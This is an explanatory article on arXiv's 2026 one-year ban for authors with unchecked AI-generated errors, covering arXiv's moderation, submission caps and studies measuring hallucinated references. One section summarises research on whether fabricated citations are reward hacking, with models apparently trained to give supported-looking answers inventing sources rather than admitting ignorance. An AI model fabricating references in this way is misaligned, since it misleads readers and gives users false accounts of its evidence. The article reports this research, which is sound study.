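# arXiv's one-year ban for authors of papers with unchecked AI-generated errors

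## arXiv and the announcement of 14 May 2026

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository where researchers post preprints: papers that they make public before peer review, or without it. Peer review is the assessment of a paper by other experts before a journal or conference accepts it. On 14 May 2026 Thomas G. Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who then chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced on the social network X that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their papers showed beyond dispute that they had not checked text from an AI system. After that year, a peer-reviewed journal or conference would have to accept their papers before arXiv took them. The whole announcement ran to five short posts, and people have read a good deal into them that is not there.

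### What arXiv is

arXiv serves eight fields, which Boboris (2026), writing on its blog, lists as physics, mathematics, statistics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering and systems science, and the quantitative sides of biology and finance. Physicists came first. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), the astronomer Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalls how preprints travelled in the 1980s. The big institutes mailed out each week's papers in envelopes and, since postage cost money, sent them only to their friends. Harvard would send a single copy to Princeton or Berkeley and nothing to many other universities. As a graduate student he sat in a hallway waiting for a professor to finish with the pile and throw it out.

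When string theory became fashionable, physicists working on it did not want to wait for new papers to arrive by post. Joanne Cohn, a postdoctoral researcher in Princeton, emailed the papers' source files to a list of colleagues, but the list grew too long for her to manage. In the summer of 1991, at the Aspen Center for Physics, somebody asked why nobody had automated the process. Paul Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had written scripts to do it by the next day.

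arXiv first ran on a computer under Ginsparg's desk and took in about ten papers a month. It now holds more than three million. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026 alone. Cornell University hosted arXiv for about 25 years. On 1 July 2026, seven weeks after the ban was announced, arXiv left Cornell and became an independent nonprofit.

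Authors post to arXiv partly for speed. A journal may take months to review a paper, but a paper submitted to arXiv in the evening is usually online the next morning, with a public date. That date supports a claim to priority, the credit for reaching a result first. Bryson (2026), an AI researcher who was a graduate student when arXiv was new, writes that people in her field now put ideas out "like a cheap patent", so that nobody can steal them, before they know whether the ideas are right.

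Physicists often read a paper on arXiv and never look at the journal version. In machine learning, according to The Next Web, researchers cite and build on arXiv papers long before they are formally published, if they ever are. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, argues in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that arXiv is displacing journals and conferences in computer science, to the point where having a complete paper there can itself confer status. So a banned author can still publish, but loses the early date and the early readers, which in some fields are most of the reason to publish.

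### Moderation and trust

A moderator, a volunteer with the highest degree in the field, checks every submission before it goes online. Moderators check that a submission belongs on arXiv, is in the right category and meets basic scholarly standards. This differs from peer review, in which journal reviewers read a paper through, question its methods and send the authors comments. Moderators send no comments. arXiv's rules also allow it to decline work that lacks originality or significance, or that contains falsified content, but most papers get only a light look. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the moderator usually glances at the title and abstract, often knows the people involved, and lets the paper through. Established authors with a clean record generally pass unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. A smaller share of papers goes on hold because they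 may be in the wrong category, out of scope, nonsense, or odd enough to need checking.

4gravitons (2026), a physicist's blog, explains that arXiv screens papers because it must keep out spam and irrelevant material to be useful to scientists, though it is not meant to judge the papers' value.

This arrangement depended on reputation. The early users were professional researchers who posted a paper when they thought it was ready, knowing that their colleagues would notice if it was wrong. Bryson remembers physicists telling her at the time that they had become more careful because competitors might now find their mistakes. The arrangement assumes that the author has read the paper. A moderator who looks at the title, abstract and names will not see a false entry in the reference list.

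### Unchecked output

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that generates text. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. An LLM composes its answers from patterns in its training text, and it can produce what researchers call hallucinations, which are false statements that read just like true ones.

A hallucinated reference is a citation, produced by an LLM, to a work that does not exist. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, explains that a general-purpose chatbot without a search function generates text in the form of a reference instead of looking one up. An invented example is "R. Halvorsen and P. Iyer, 'Adaptive mesh memory in turbulent plasma flow', *Journal of Computational Plasma Letters* 12 (2019), 88–104". Neither the article nor the journal exists, but nothing in the entry looks wrong. Some hallucinated references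 attach the names of real researchers to a title they never wrote. Tay distinguishes hallucinated references from small errors such as a wrong year, which often come from a faulty database record and not from an LLM. He also distinguishes them from citations of a real paper for something it does not show, which can be a worse fault and are much harder to spot. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, calls scientific citations a "uniquely verifiable object". A cited work either exists or does not, whereas there is no such test for a clumsy or vague paragraph.

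A meta-comment is a remark by the LLM to its user that the author has left in the paper. An invented example is a discussion section that ends with "I have kept this under 150 words, as you asked. Shall I add a sentence on limitations?" These sentences are addressed to the author, which shows that someone pasted in a chatbot's reply and nobody then read the page carefully.

### The five posts

Dietterich posted his thread, addressed to arXiv authors, at 19:03 UTC. He began by saying that by signing a paper, each author takes full responsibility for all of it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". In his second post, he applied this to AI tools, saying that authors are responsible for any plagiarism, bias, mistakes, incorrect references or misleading text that a tool produces and that ends up in their paper.

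Dietterich's third post gave the standard of evidence for the penalties, which he said arXiv had "recently clarified". They would apply where a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". arXiv therefore has to prove that the authors failed to check the output; using a model is not itself an offence. He justified the severity of the penalties by saying that "we can't trust anything in the paper". This doesn't mean the results are false, since a paper with one invented reference may still contain a correct theorem. But readers of a preprint have no reviewer's opinion to rely on, so they depend on the author to have checked the work. Once they know the author did not check one part, they have little reason to assume the rest was checked.

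The penalty was a one-year ban from submitting to arXiv, after which a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" must accept an author's papers before arXiv will. Banned authors can still read arXiv, which is open to everyone. Dietterich gave no end date for the peer-review condition. 4gravitons interpreted it as a kind of "probation" covering the next few papers, and the practice Sigurðsson later described to CERN Courier (2026) is closer to that than to a lifelong condition.

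Dietterich closed by giving hallucinated references and meta-comments as examples of incontrovertible evidence. He quoted two meta-comments. One is the offer that follows a draft summary, "would you like me to make any changes?" The other is an instruction accompanying a table of made-up data, to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments". The leftover offer shows carelessness about wording. The unfilled table is worse because it means the paper presents numbers nobody measured, but both carry the same one-year ban. Since these are only examples, arXiv can treat other things as proof.

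### What arXiv had already written down

Dietterich took the first two posts almost word for word from the section on generative AI already in arXiv's moderation policy. He mistakenly attributed the text to the Code of Conduct, which has only a broader duty to represent one's work honestly, be accountable for one's own decisions and follow arXiv's policies. The mistake doesn't change authors' obligations, since the Code requires them to follow the moderation policy anyway, but readers who look for the rule in the Code won't find it.

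The policy also contains two requirements that he left out. Authors must report any significant use of text-generating AI, as they would report an instrument or software, in line with the customs of their field. arXiv reasons that such tools produce errors as well as useful results, so readers need to know about their use to judge the work. Authors also may not list an AI tool as an author. He attached no penalty in the thread to breaking either requirement.

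arXiv could already impose both parts of the penalty, the suspension and the peer-review condition, at its discretion and with no set duration. Under the Code of Conduct, a breach can bring a warning or a suspension, and arXiv's enforcement rules include suspending someone's right to submit for "a designated period". Under the moderation policy, arXiv may require some authors to submit only work that conventional journals have published. Dietterich announced a fixed penalty for this kind of evidence: a one-year ban, after which submissions must first pass peer review. CERN Courier described the change as enforcement rather than a new rule, and reported that internal discussions had dealt with how to apply the existing policies consistently to AI-generated content. That description seems right about authors' duty, but it slightly understates the change in the penalty, because an author who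 read the policies on 13 May could not have known that one pasted bibliography would lead to a one-year ban.

An author who reads only arXiv's policies still cannot learn of the one-year ban. In late November 2026 the moderation policy contained the clause on responsibility but did not mention the ban, although arXiv had by then updated it with the October limit on how many papers an author may submit. The Code of Conduct and the enforcement rules do not mention the penalty either, at least in versions that still refer to Cornell and so may predate the separation. In January arXiv's blog announced a change to the rules for new authors, but it carried no post about the ban between then and the move to independence in July.

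FlowingData, a blog on statistics and data graphics, soon remarked that it would help to put the rule on arXiv's own site and not only on X. Tay made the same observation but advised researchers to treat the rule as real, since Dietterich had also set it out in an interview with *Nature*. Sigurðsson's account in July confirmed that the rule is arXiv's and not just one section chair's, but authors still have to go to the posts on X for the exact terms.

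### Two misreadings

Some early coverage gave the impression that arXiv was banning AI-written text. 404 Media opened its report by saying that arXiv would ban authors who submit "obviously AI-generated work", and the Times Higher Education headline referred to authors "submitting AI content". Both articles later quoted the actual standard. But Times Higher Education also merged two of Dietterich's posts, which made it seem that incontrovertible evidence of "biased content" from an LLM was enough for a ban. Dietterich had written that authors are responsible for such content, but that the ban requires proof that they had not checked it.

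Research Information, a trade magazine, correctly noted in its report of the thread that arXiv does not prohibit AI tools in preparing manuscripts, and Boboris confirmed in October that arXiv permits AI as a tool in support of research. A physicist who writes English with difficulty and has an LLM draft every paragraph is within the rules if she corrects the draft, looks up each reference and reports how she used the tool. A colleague who writes thirty pages himself but pastes in a chatbot's bibliography unread faces a ban if one of the works does not exist.

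In a reply under his thread, Dietterich said that arXiv runs "a standard LLM detection algorithm" to pick out papers that need scrutiny. Text that resembles an LLM's may therefore prompt a closer look at a paper, but by the standard he set, it is not grounds for banning the author. The Next Web is thus only partly right that arXiv can enforce the rule without an AI-detection system, which it sees as a practical advantage because such systems are still unreliable on well-edited text.

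The rule applies to every field on arXiv, though it is easy to misread as covering only computer science, given who announced it. The thread was addressed to all arXiv authors and described a one-year ban from the whole site. Sigurðsson, whose job spans every field on arXiv, described the rule to CERN Courier in the same general terms and explained how arXiv would apply it to physics collaborations with thousands of members.

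## The rise in submissions and the limits arXiv has set

The ban of May 2026 was one of several restrictions that arXiv introduced within a year. In October 2025 it stopped taking unreviewed surveys and opinion papers in computer science. That winter, arXiv made it harder for new authors to start submitting and began to require an English version of every paper. In October 2026 it capped how many papers a person may submit each month. arXiv introduced most of these restrictions because of the number of submissions, each of which volunteers have to look at.

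### Growth since 2016

Boboris reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total more than doubled in the first eight years, then nearly doubled again in the next two.

Some press figures seem inconsistent with these. Physics Today reported roughly 24,000 submissions a month at the start of 2026, but that was an average, which lags behind the current total when submissions are rising this fast. The sources conflict more seriously on computer science. Gault (2026) reported in 404 Media that computer science submissions had grown sixfold in two years, but 闻乐 (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives the sixfold growth only for cs.AI, the category within computer science that covers artificial intelligence.

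The narrower version must be correct. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) counts arXiv papers by field, and its tables add up to about 104,000 in computer science for 2024, or some 8,700 a month. Six times that would be 52,000 a month, more than arXiv received from all fields in September 2026. The tables also show that annual computer science papers doubled between 2023 and 2025, from about 76,000 to 154,000. Mathematics grew by about 60% over the same period, so the rise isn't confined to the fields that build AI.

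AI's share of the growth is harder to estimate than most commentary suggests. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) writes that AI drives most of it. Elazar and Antoniak's figures allow a rough check through 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the annual number of computer science papers rose by about 77,000, while the number whose abstracts Pangram, a commercial detector, classified as LLM-written rose from about 2,000 to about 31,600. Even if none of those extra LLM-written papers would have existed without an LLM, they would account for less than two-fifths of the growth. In mathematics, the share is about 7%.

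This check probably understates the effect of AI. Pangram analyzes only prose, so it misses an author who used a model to write the code and run the analysis but wrote the abstract himself. The figures also stop before 2026, when AI tools could do much more. Still, a good part of the rise up to 2025 came from papers whose abstracts show no sign of an LLM.

### How language models raise output

An LLM can shorten almost every stage of writing a paper. Gault mentions researchers using LLMs to go through large datasets, write code, design parts of experiments and draft the text. 闻乐 recalls an extreme demonstration that *Nature* covered in February 2026. Raphael Wimmer, who studies how people interact with computers, used an AI tool called Prism to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never carried out.

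Boboris writes that, before AI, the "practical limit" to how many papers a person could produce independently was easy to see, so arXiv could recognise someone far above it as a likely problem. The limit is now "up for debate", because a careful researcher with good tools may finish work faster than anyone could five years ago.

arXiv's complaint is about particular kinds of paper. As Gault reports, it has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope", more dense papers written by AI, and more "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles. Take a team that has tested one method on four datasets. It could always have written four papers instead of one, but each would have needed its own introduction, its own account of earlier work and its own reference list, and the tedium of writing all that discouraged people from splitting. An LLM can produce those parts in minutes.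 They are also the parts in which hallucinated references turn up, since they consist largely of citations.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kusumegi, Yang, Ginsparg and colleagues tried to measure how LLM use affects individual researchers' output. They studied about two million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). To detect LLM text, they compared abstracts from before ChatGPT with LLM-rewritten versions, then looked for the same differences in wording in later abstracts. They treated an author's first abstract with clear signs of LLM text as the point when that author began using LLMs, and compared the author's output with that of authors who showed no such signs.

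After adoption, authors posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on bioRxiv and SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing the extra work of writing in a foreign language. This is a reason not to treat all the additional papers as junk, since some report research that would otherwise have waited months to be written up in English.

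The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Researchers chose for themselves whether to use an LLM, and someone with several finished projects to write up has a good reason to start. Such a person would have posted more papers that year anyway. The data also end in mid-2024, so they provide little evidence about the AI agents that researchers use now.

The same study found that good prose had become a worse guide to good research. More complex language went with a higher chance of journal publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among papers with LLM text. The finding bears directly on how arXiv works, and arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, co-wrote the study. Fluent scientific English used to take skill and time, and people who wrote carefully had usually done careful research, so readers could use the writing as a quick, imperfect test of the work.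 Anyone can now get the same fluency from an LLM, even with no findings to report.

Journal reviewers can still judge a paper by its methods and data. An arXiv moderator works quickly, often sees little more than the title and abstract, and has lost one of the few clues available. This helps explain why arXiv gives so much weight to a hallucinated reference or a leftover meta-comment, which is still some evidence of how the author worked.

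### What volume does to moderators

Boboris reports that September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. Not every ticket means a bad paper, but each one takes someone's attention, and the moderators also have research jobs.

Dietterich, who by October 2026 chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were sending in many low-quality papers. He said they took up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks. A doubtful paper takes longer to moderate than a sound one because the moderator has to read further and may also have to put the paper on hold or answer an author who objects.

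A contact inside arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that an automatic filter uses titles and abstracts to flag likely surveys, and that a moderator then decides on the flagged papers. The filter has limited benefit because a person must still look at every flagged paper, and the number of flagged papers rises with total submissions.

Outsiders can't see how much arXiv turns away. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on submissions that never appeared on the site but did not get it. Dietterich gave no number for his "small proportion" of authors. His claim is plausible because he sees the queue, but nobody outside arXiv can check it. The blog Economist Writing Every Day quotes Sigurðsson on the rejected papers: "some of it is really really egregious".

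Sigurðsson connected those rejections with the ban, saying that its purpose was largely to "throttle" such material so that newcomers and bad actors could not keep trying. An author whose paper is only rejected can easily change the title and send it in again, and a moderator then has to deal with it again. By this account, the one-year ban is partly a way to control volume, although Dietterich had justified it in May by the loss of trust in a paper with unchecked errors.

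### Surveys and position papers

The first of the recent limits came on 31 October 2025, when arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept survey and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A survey, or review article, summarises existing research on a topic, while a position paper, which 404 Media likens to a newspaper opinion piece, argues for an opinion. Neither type needs an experiment or a proof, so an LLM can produce a passable one from the published literature alone.

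arXiv maintained that this was technically not a new rule. According to The Decoder, such papers had never been among the types that arXiv officially accepts, and moderators had let them in at their own discretion. Elazar and Antoniak call it a change in fact if not in form, which seems fair, given that thousands of surveys a year had been getting in. arXiv also said that it might extend the practice to other fields if they saw similar waves of AI-generated papers.

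Elazar and Antoniak tested the reasoning behind the rule because arXiv had published no numbers to support it. They needed to know which papers were surveys or position papers, and which contained LLM text. To sort the papers by type, they labelled 200 computer science papers by hand, then used Gemma 2, an open LLM from Google, to classify well over 100,000 others from computer science and three more fields by title and abstract. It scored 92 out of 100 on hand-labelled test papers, on a measure that penalises both missed surveys and papers wrongly classed as surveys.

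They used two detectors to find LLM text. Pangram classifies one abstract at a time, while Alpha estimates the share of LLM text in a group of papers from how often certain adjectives occur. They ran both on papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, so any detection is almost certainly a mistake. Pangram detected no LLM text. Alpha wrongly estimated the LLM share at 13.1% for surveys and 1.9% for other papers, presumably because surveys have always used more of the adjectives that are common in LLM text.

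They corrected Alpha's estimates for this. If *p* is Alpha's estimated share and *f* is its share of false detections in the older papers, the corrected share is (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). For surveys, a raw estimate of 30% drops to about 19%. The correction assumes that Alpha misses no LLM text and that its false detection rate has not changed since 2022.

arXiv turned out to be right about the proportions. In 2025, by the corrected Alpha estimate, 28.2% of computer science surveys and position papers were LLM-generated, against 18.9% of other papers. Pangram showed a wider gap, 43.3% against 23.3%. Both detectors found steep rises since 2023 in both groups.

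Surveys and position papers made up only about 8% of computer science papers, so they account for a minority of the estimated LLM-generated papers. Elazar and Antoniak estimate from Pangram's results that 4,783 surveys and position papers were LLM-generated in 2025, compared with 26,801 other papers, almost six times as many. With Alpha, the ratio is nearly eight to one. (The percentages they quote for Pangram are slightly higher than its counts imply, but the ratio is close to six either way.) They remark that arXiv would do better to ban everything except surveys if it wanted to save moderators' time.

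Pangram found no sign of an LLM in the abstracts of roughly 7,300 of the 12,100 surveys and position papers from 2025. A rule that keeps out all such papers until a journal or conference accepts them therefore holds back about three apparently human-written papers for every two that look LLM-generated. Some of the 7,300 would have passed peer review and appeared on arXiv anyway, but later.

That is a strong argument against the rule as a way to reduce LLM text, but a weaker one against it as a way to save moderators' time, which was arXiv's stated concern. Elazar and Antoniak could count only papers that arXiv had posted. If moderators were already rejecting large numbers of worthless surveys, those surveys took up a lot of time but don't appear in the data. An LLM-written abstract also doesn't prove that a paper is bad. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer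 science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of the papers. Many authors had apparently used an LLM for the abstract and written much of the rest themselves. An ordinary research paper of that kind may give moderators no trouble, unlike an LLM-written survey with no ideas in it.

The rule also affects some areas of computer science much more than others. Surveys and position papers make up 49.2% of Computers and Society, which covers the social side of computing, but only 2.4% of Computer Vision. arXiv said that regular research on the social impact of technology was unaffected. But papers in that area often combine an argument, a review of earlier work and some data, and a moderator has to decide which of these the paper mainly is. Somebody who writes about AI in education may therefore run into the rule often.

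### New authors and the English requirement

In January 2026 arXiv changed its rules on endorsement, the approval a new author needs before submitting. An academic email address used to be enough, but Gault reports that a new author now needs an endorsement from someone who has already published on arXiv. Unlike the survey rule, which applies to a particular kind of paper, this requirement applies before a new author can submit any paper and depends on whom the author knows.

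A university email address had come to prove little, since every first-year student has one. Finding an established researcher who will vouch for you takes more effort, and it's hard to do repeatedly under different names. The requirement hurts people with real results and no contacts, such as a researcher at a small college where nobody else uses arXiv.

The evidence that newcomers are the main source of LLM text is weak. Elazar and Antoniak found that Pangram flagged the abstracts of 11% of papers by authors with few well-cited publications, compared with 7% for the most established authors. They warn against relying on this result because the database they used for author records had errors in 9 of the 20 profiles they checked, mostly junior researchers mixed up with senior ones of the same name. The gap is small even if the figures are right. Endorsement also doesn't stop an established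 author from submitting a paper every week.

The English requirement, which arXiv announced in November 2025, also relates to moderation. Ralph Wijers, then chair of the editorial advisory council, told Physics Today that moderators can't judge whether a paper is appropriate if they can't read it. He added that papers in English reach more people. The announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks, which arXiv's administrators described as a record.

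### Two submissions a month

The submission cap, in force since 1 October 2026, is the broadest of these limits. Each person may make two new submissions per calendar month across all fields and have no more than three active at any time. The limit of three active submissions dates from 2024, according to a summary by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026).

闻乐 explains that a rejected paper still counts toward the limit of two submissions a month, because a moderator has had to deal with it. A paper doesn't count if the submitter deletes it before arXiv announces it. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines and advises authors to plan ahead. Revised versions of existing papers have a separate limit of one a week, which begins only after the fifth version.

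arXiv had limited individual authors before, but at the moderators' discretion and only when someone was far above the normal rate. That worked while everybody could agree on what was normal. A fixed number relieves moderators of deciding whether a particular person's eleven papers in a month are believable, and of arguing with him about it. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" that gives arXiv time to improve its tools and to work out what authors with advanced AI should be allowed to do.

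Dietterich attributes the trouble to a small proportion of authors, yet the cap applies to everyone. Most people will never notice it, since two submissions a month allow 24 papers a year, not counting those that co-authors submit. The cap affects people who write a great deal, and some of them write good papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that prolific authors say there are explanations for their output. The science journalist Elise Cutts has less sympathy. In *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (2026), she treats the pressure to publish as the problem to fix.

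Avasthi (2026), who says at the top of her post that she drafted it with Claude, objects to the principle. She argues that AI removed a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and that arXiv's policy has reimposed one based on how much time its volunteers have. The amount of science that enters the record each month, in her view, then depends on how many moderators arXiv has rather than how much research people have done. She describes researchers who can now get from a question to a result in days with AI tools and automated laboratories, and says this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results.

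She is right about where the number comes from, and arXiv more or less admits it. But her argument assumes that arXiv could accept everything without making anyone worse off. As long as moderators check each paper, a large batch from one author delays everyone else's papers. Moderators' time therefore limits what gets posted with or without a cap, and the cap changes who has to wait. Her objection will be stronger if arXiv improves its tools and still keeps the limit at two.

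Groups can also get around the cap more easily than people who work alone, because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. telescoper expects large collaborations to have different members take turns. A group of five can post ten papers a month that way, while somebody who works alone can post two, even if the group's papers are all small parts of a single study. The endorsement rule limits this a little, because each new submitter needs an established author to vouch for them.

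In October, the cap's first month, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, which Times Higher Education reports as another record. That is about 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is weak evidence, but the total has clearly not fallen. If everyone kept to the limit, at least 21,000 different people submitted papers that month, so a few very prolific authors can't account for much of the volume, though they could still account for much of arXiv's workload, which is what Dietterich complained about. The number of support tickets and the time papers spend on hold would be better measures of the cap's effect than the number of submissions.

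## How common hallucinated references are and who submits them

A single hallucinated reference can bring a ban, so the rule's reach depends on how many papers contain one. The most thorough count is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Yin, Paul Ginsparg and four others, which came out in the same month as the ban. They estimate that in August 2025 about one in 250 references in new arXiv papers named a work that does not exist. Newer models make this mistake less often in at least some tests, but counts of hallucinated references in published papers were still rising in early 2026.

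### How a model comes to cite nothing

An LLM writes text in small pieces, choosing each to be a likely continuation of the text so far. References are easy to imitate this way because their parts come in a fixed order. If a user asks for a source on turbulence in plasma, the model produces a surname common in the field, a title made of the field's usual words, a journal that suits the title, and a recent year. Each part fits the ones before it, whether or not the paper exists. This works well enough for a famous paper, because the true reference appears so often in the training text that it is also the most likely continuation. If few people have cited a paper, its reference appears too rarely for the model to reproduce it, so the model blends parts of other references.

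Nature (2026) describes a reference of this kind that alarmed the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, did not lead to his preprint. Models also tend to generate famous names. When Yin and colleagues could link the names in a hallucinated reference to real people, those people had published 68.8% more papers than the researchers named in comparable genuine references. This makes the reference more convincing to a reader who half remembers the name.

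*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models invent references when they cannot search the web. The researchers took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% had a title that matched nothing in four databases. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only about half the time. When it got the list wrong, it usually had the first author right and invented the others. Fifty of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference. The models hardly ever reproduced it and generally made up a different one, so a blacklist of known fakes would be of little use.

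A model that doesn't know of a suitable reference could say so, but only two of the 26 models declined with any regularity. One of those, Claude Opus 4.8, refused about half the requests and still fabricated a fifth of the references it gave. Training may partly explain why models rarely decline. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and testing reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Naboulsi also tests whether models learn to supply references because references make an answer look supported to anyone who doesn't check them.

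The experiment put 900 questions to twelve versions of open-weight models, taken from different stages of training. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The others were trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. When asked for citations, the further-trained versions fabricated far more and the base models slightly less, with a gap of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. Asking for citations also raised fabrication by 12.6 or 28.4 points more than asking for a longer answer did, depending on the version of the analysis, so length alone isn't the cause. Naboulsi still concludes only that training for good-looking answers may be to blame. A model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce citations on request, whether or not it knew any. The models were also small by current standards.

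Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found something similar in 36 documents they generated with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1 and two other systems. Documents generated under stricter citation demands had more invalid references. Without such demands, the systems more often made unsupported claims. An author who finishes a draft and then tells a chatbot to add fifteen references therefore makes invented references more likely.

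A model with a search tool queries a database or the web and writes the reference from the real records it receives. That removes the main cause of the error, but the search may find nothing suitable, and the model may then invent a reference. It may also find the right record and complete it from memory, adding co-authors who had nothing to do with the paper, so Topaz and colleagues recommend that the database supply the full record. In law, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that commercial research tools built on retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. Those rates cover wrong statements of law as well as invented cases, so they aren't rates of fake citations.

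A hallucinated reference ends up in a paper only if the author also fails to catch it. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied and pasted entries in BibTeX, a common file format for references, without checking them.

### Counting references that match nothing

Yin and colleagues took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated between January 2020 and August 2025 and searched for each title in three steps. They first searched two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for misprints. Two titles matched if they differed by at most three single-character edits or a tenth of their combined length, or if the longer one began or ended with the shorter. This step matched 95.1% of the references. Next, an LLM, GPT-4o-mini, removed news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. A second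 search of the databases then left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles, accepting a title if they found the work itself or at least three citations of it.

A reference that fails all three steps is unmatched, but not necessarily hallucinated. No database holds every real work, and journals in languages other than English are often missing or listed under a translated title. People also cited nonexistent works long before chatbots. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) discusses one with 43 citations in Google Scholar and warns that an LLM need not have been the source.

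Yin and colleagues therefore estimate the overall rate of hallucinated references without trying to identify individual ones. They treat the rate of unmatched references in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, as the normal level of misprints and database gaps, and count only the excess. For example, if 3 in 1,000 references were unmatched then and 7 in 1,000 are unmatched now, the estimated hallucination rate would be 4 in 1,000. The subtraction is reasonable because the unmatched rate had been fairly steady from 2020 to late 2022.

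In practice they use a regression to estimate the excess rate for each month, holding constant the journals and conferences cited. Without this adjustment, an increase in citations to poorly indexed journals would look like a rise in hallucination. The number of hallucinated references in month *t* is then *N*ₜ = *R*ₜ × *ε*ₜ, where *R*ₜ is the number of references that month and *ε*ₜ is the excess rate.

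The excess grew through 2023, then climbed most steeply from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. By August 2025 it had reached these levels:

| Collection | Papers examined | Hallucinated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

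PubMed Central is the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical journal articles. Yin and colleagues examined a tenth of its recent open-access papers. Their count of 8,140 must have been scaled up to cover all of those papers, because 0.27% of the sample's references in an average month would be fewer than 800.

An average paper has about 30 references, so arXiv's rate of 0.39% means one hallucinated reference for every eight or nine papers. SSRN's rate is much higher, and the rise there also appears when Yin and colleagues count only social science papers, so the recent arrival of natural science and medical papers doesn't explain it. They found markedly higher rates in the social sciences and computer science, where researchers use LLMs heavily, than in other fields. Within arXiv, subfields with more signs of LLM writing had more hallucinated references (a correlation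 of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of these signs.

Most press reports quote a total of 146,932 hallucinated references across the four collections in 2025, but part of that figure is a projection. The data end in August, and Yin and colleagues estimated the last four months by extending an exponential curve fitted to the earlier counts. Their estimates for August add up to 12,738. Even if every earlier month had been as high as August, the first eight months would total about 102,000. The projection therefore accounts for at least 45,000 references, and probably more, because the earlier months were lower.

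### How far the estimate can be trusted

The method undercounts hallucinated references. It detects only titles that don't exist, so it misses real titles with invented authors and real papers cited for claims they don't support. Yin and colleagues think miscited real papers are more common than nonexistent titles. The lenient rule for Google Scholar also lets through any fake reference that has already spread to a few other papers, as Tay's example had. These entries are accumulating, so this kind of check will become less reliable.

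The researchers also had to leave out references with no title, which made up 18.2% of the total. Physicists often cite only the authors, journal, volume and page, so the estimate probably covers physics papers least well.

The estimate could also be too high, because the method would count anything else that made references harder to find after 2022 as hallucination. For example, databases might not yet have indexed many of the papers that authors cited in the summer of 2025. To test the estimate, eight students searched the web by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. The share they found not to exist roughly matched the share the statistical method predicted. With only 100 references per collection, the students' figure could be off by up to ten percentage points, but their search should have revealed an indexing delay big enough to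 explain most of the rise.

The estimate is an average over very many references, so it can't establish that any particular one is hallucinated, which arXiv would need to prove before banning anyone.

### Who submits them

To find out whose papers contain these references, Yin and colleagues paired each paper that had an unmatched reference with a randomly chosen paper from the same month and field that had none. They compared how much the papers' last authors, who are the senior authors in many sciences, had published before 2023. Since some unmatched references are honest errors, they weighted the comparison by the estimated probability that an LLM had invented the reference.

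On arXiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer papers than their counterparts. The gap was 73.2% on SSRN but only 27.4% in PubMed Central. Mathematics papers usually list authors alphabetically, but the pattern also held when Yin and colleagues looked at each paper's most prolific author instead of its last. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of hallucinated references than papers by larger teams.

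Two explanations seem likely, and both could be true. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a plausible title is unknown in the field. A paper with eight authors also has more people who might read the reference list, though possibly none of them will.

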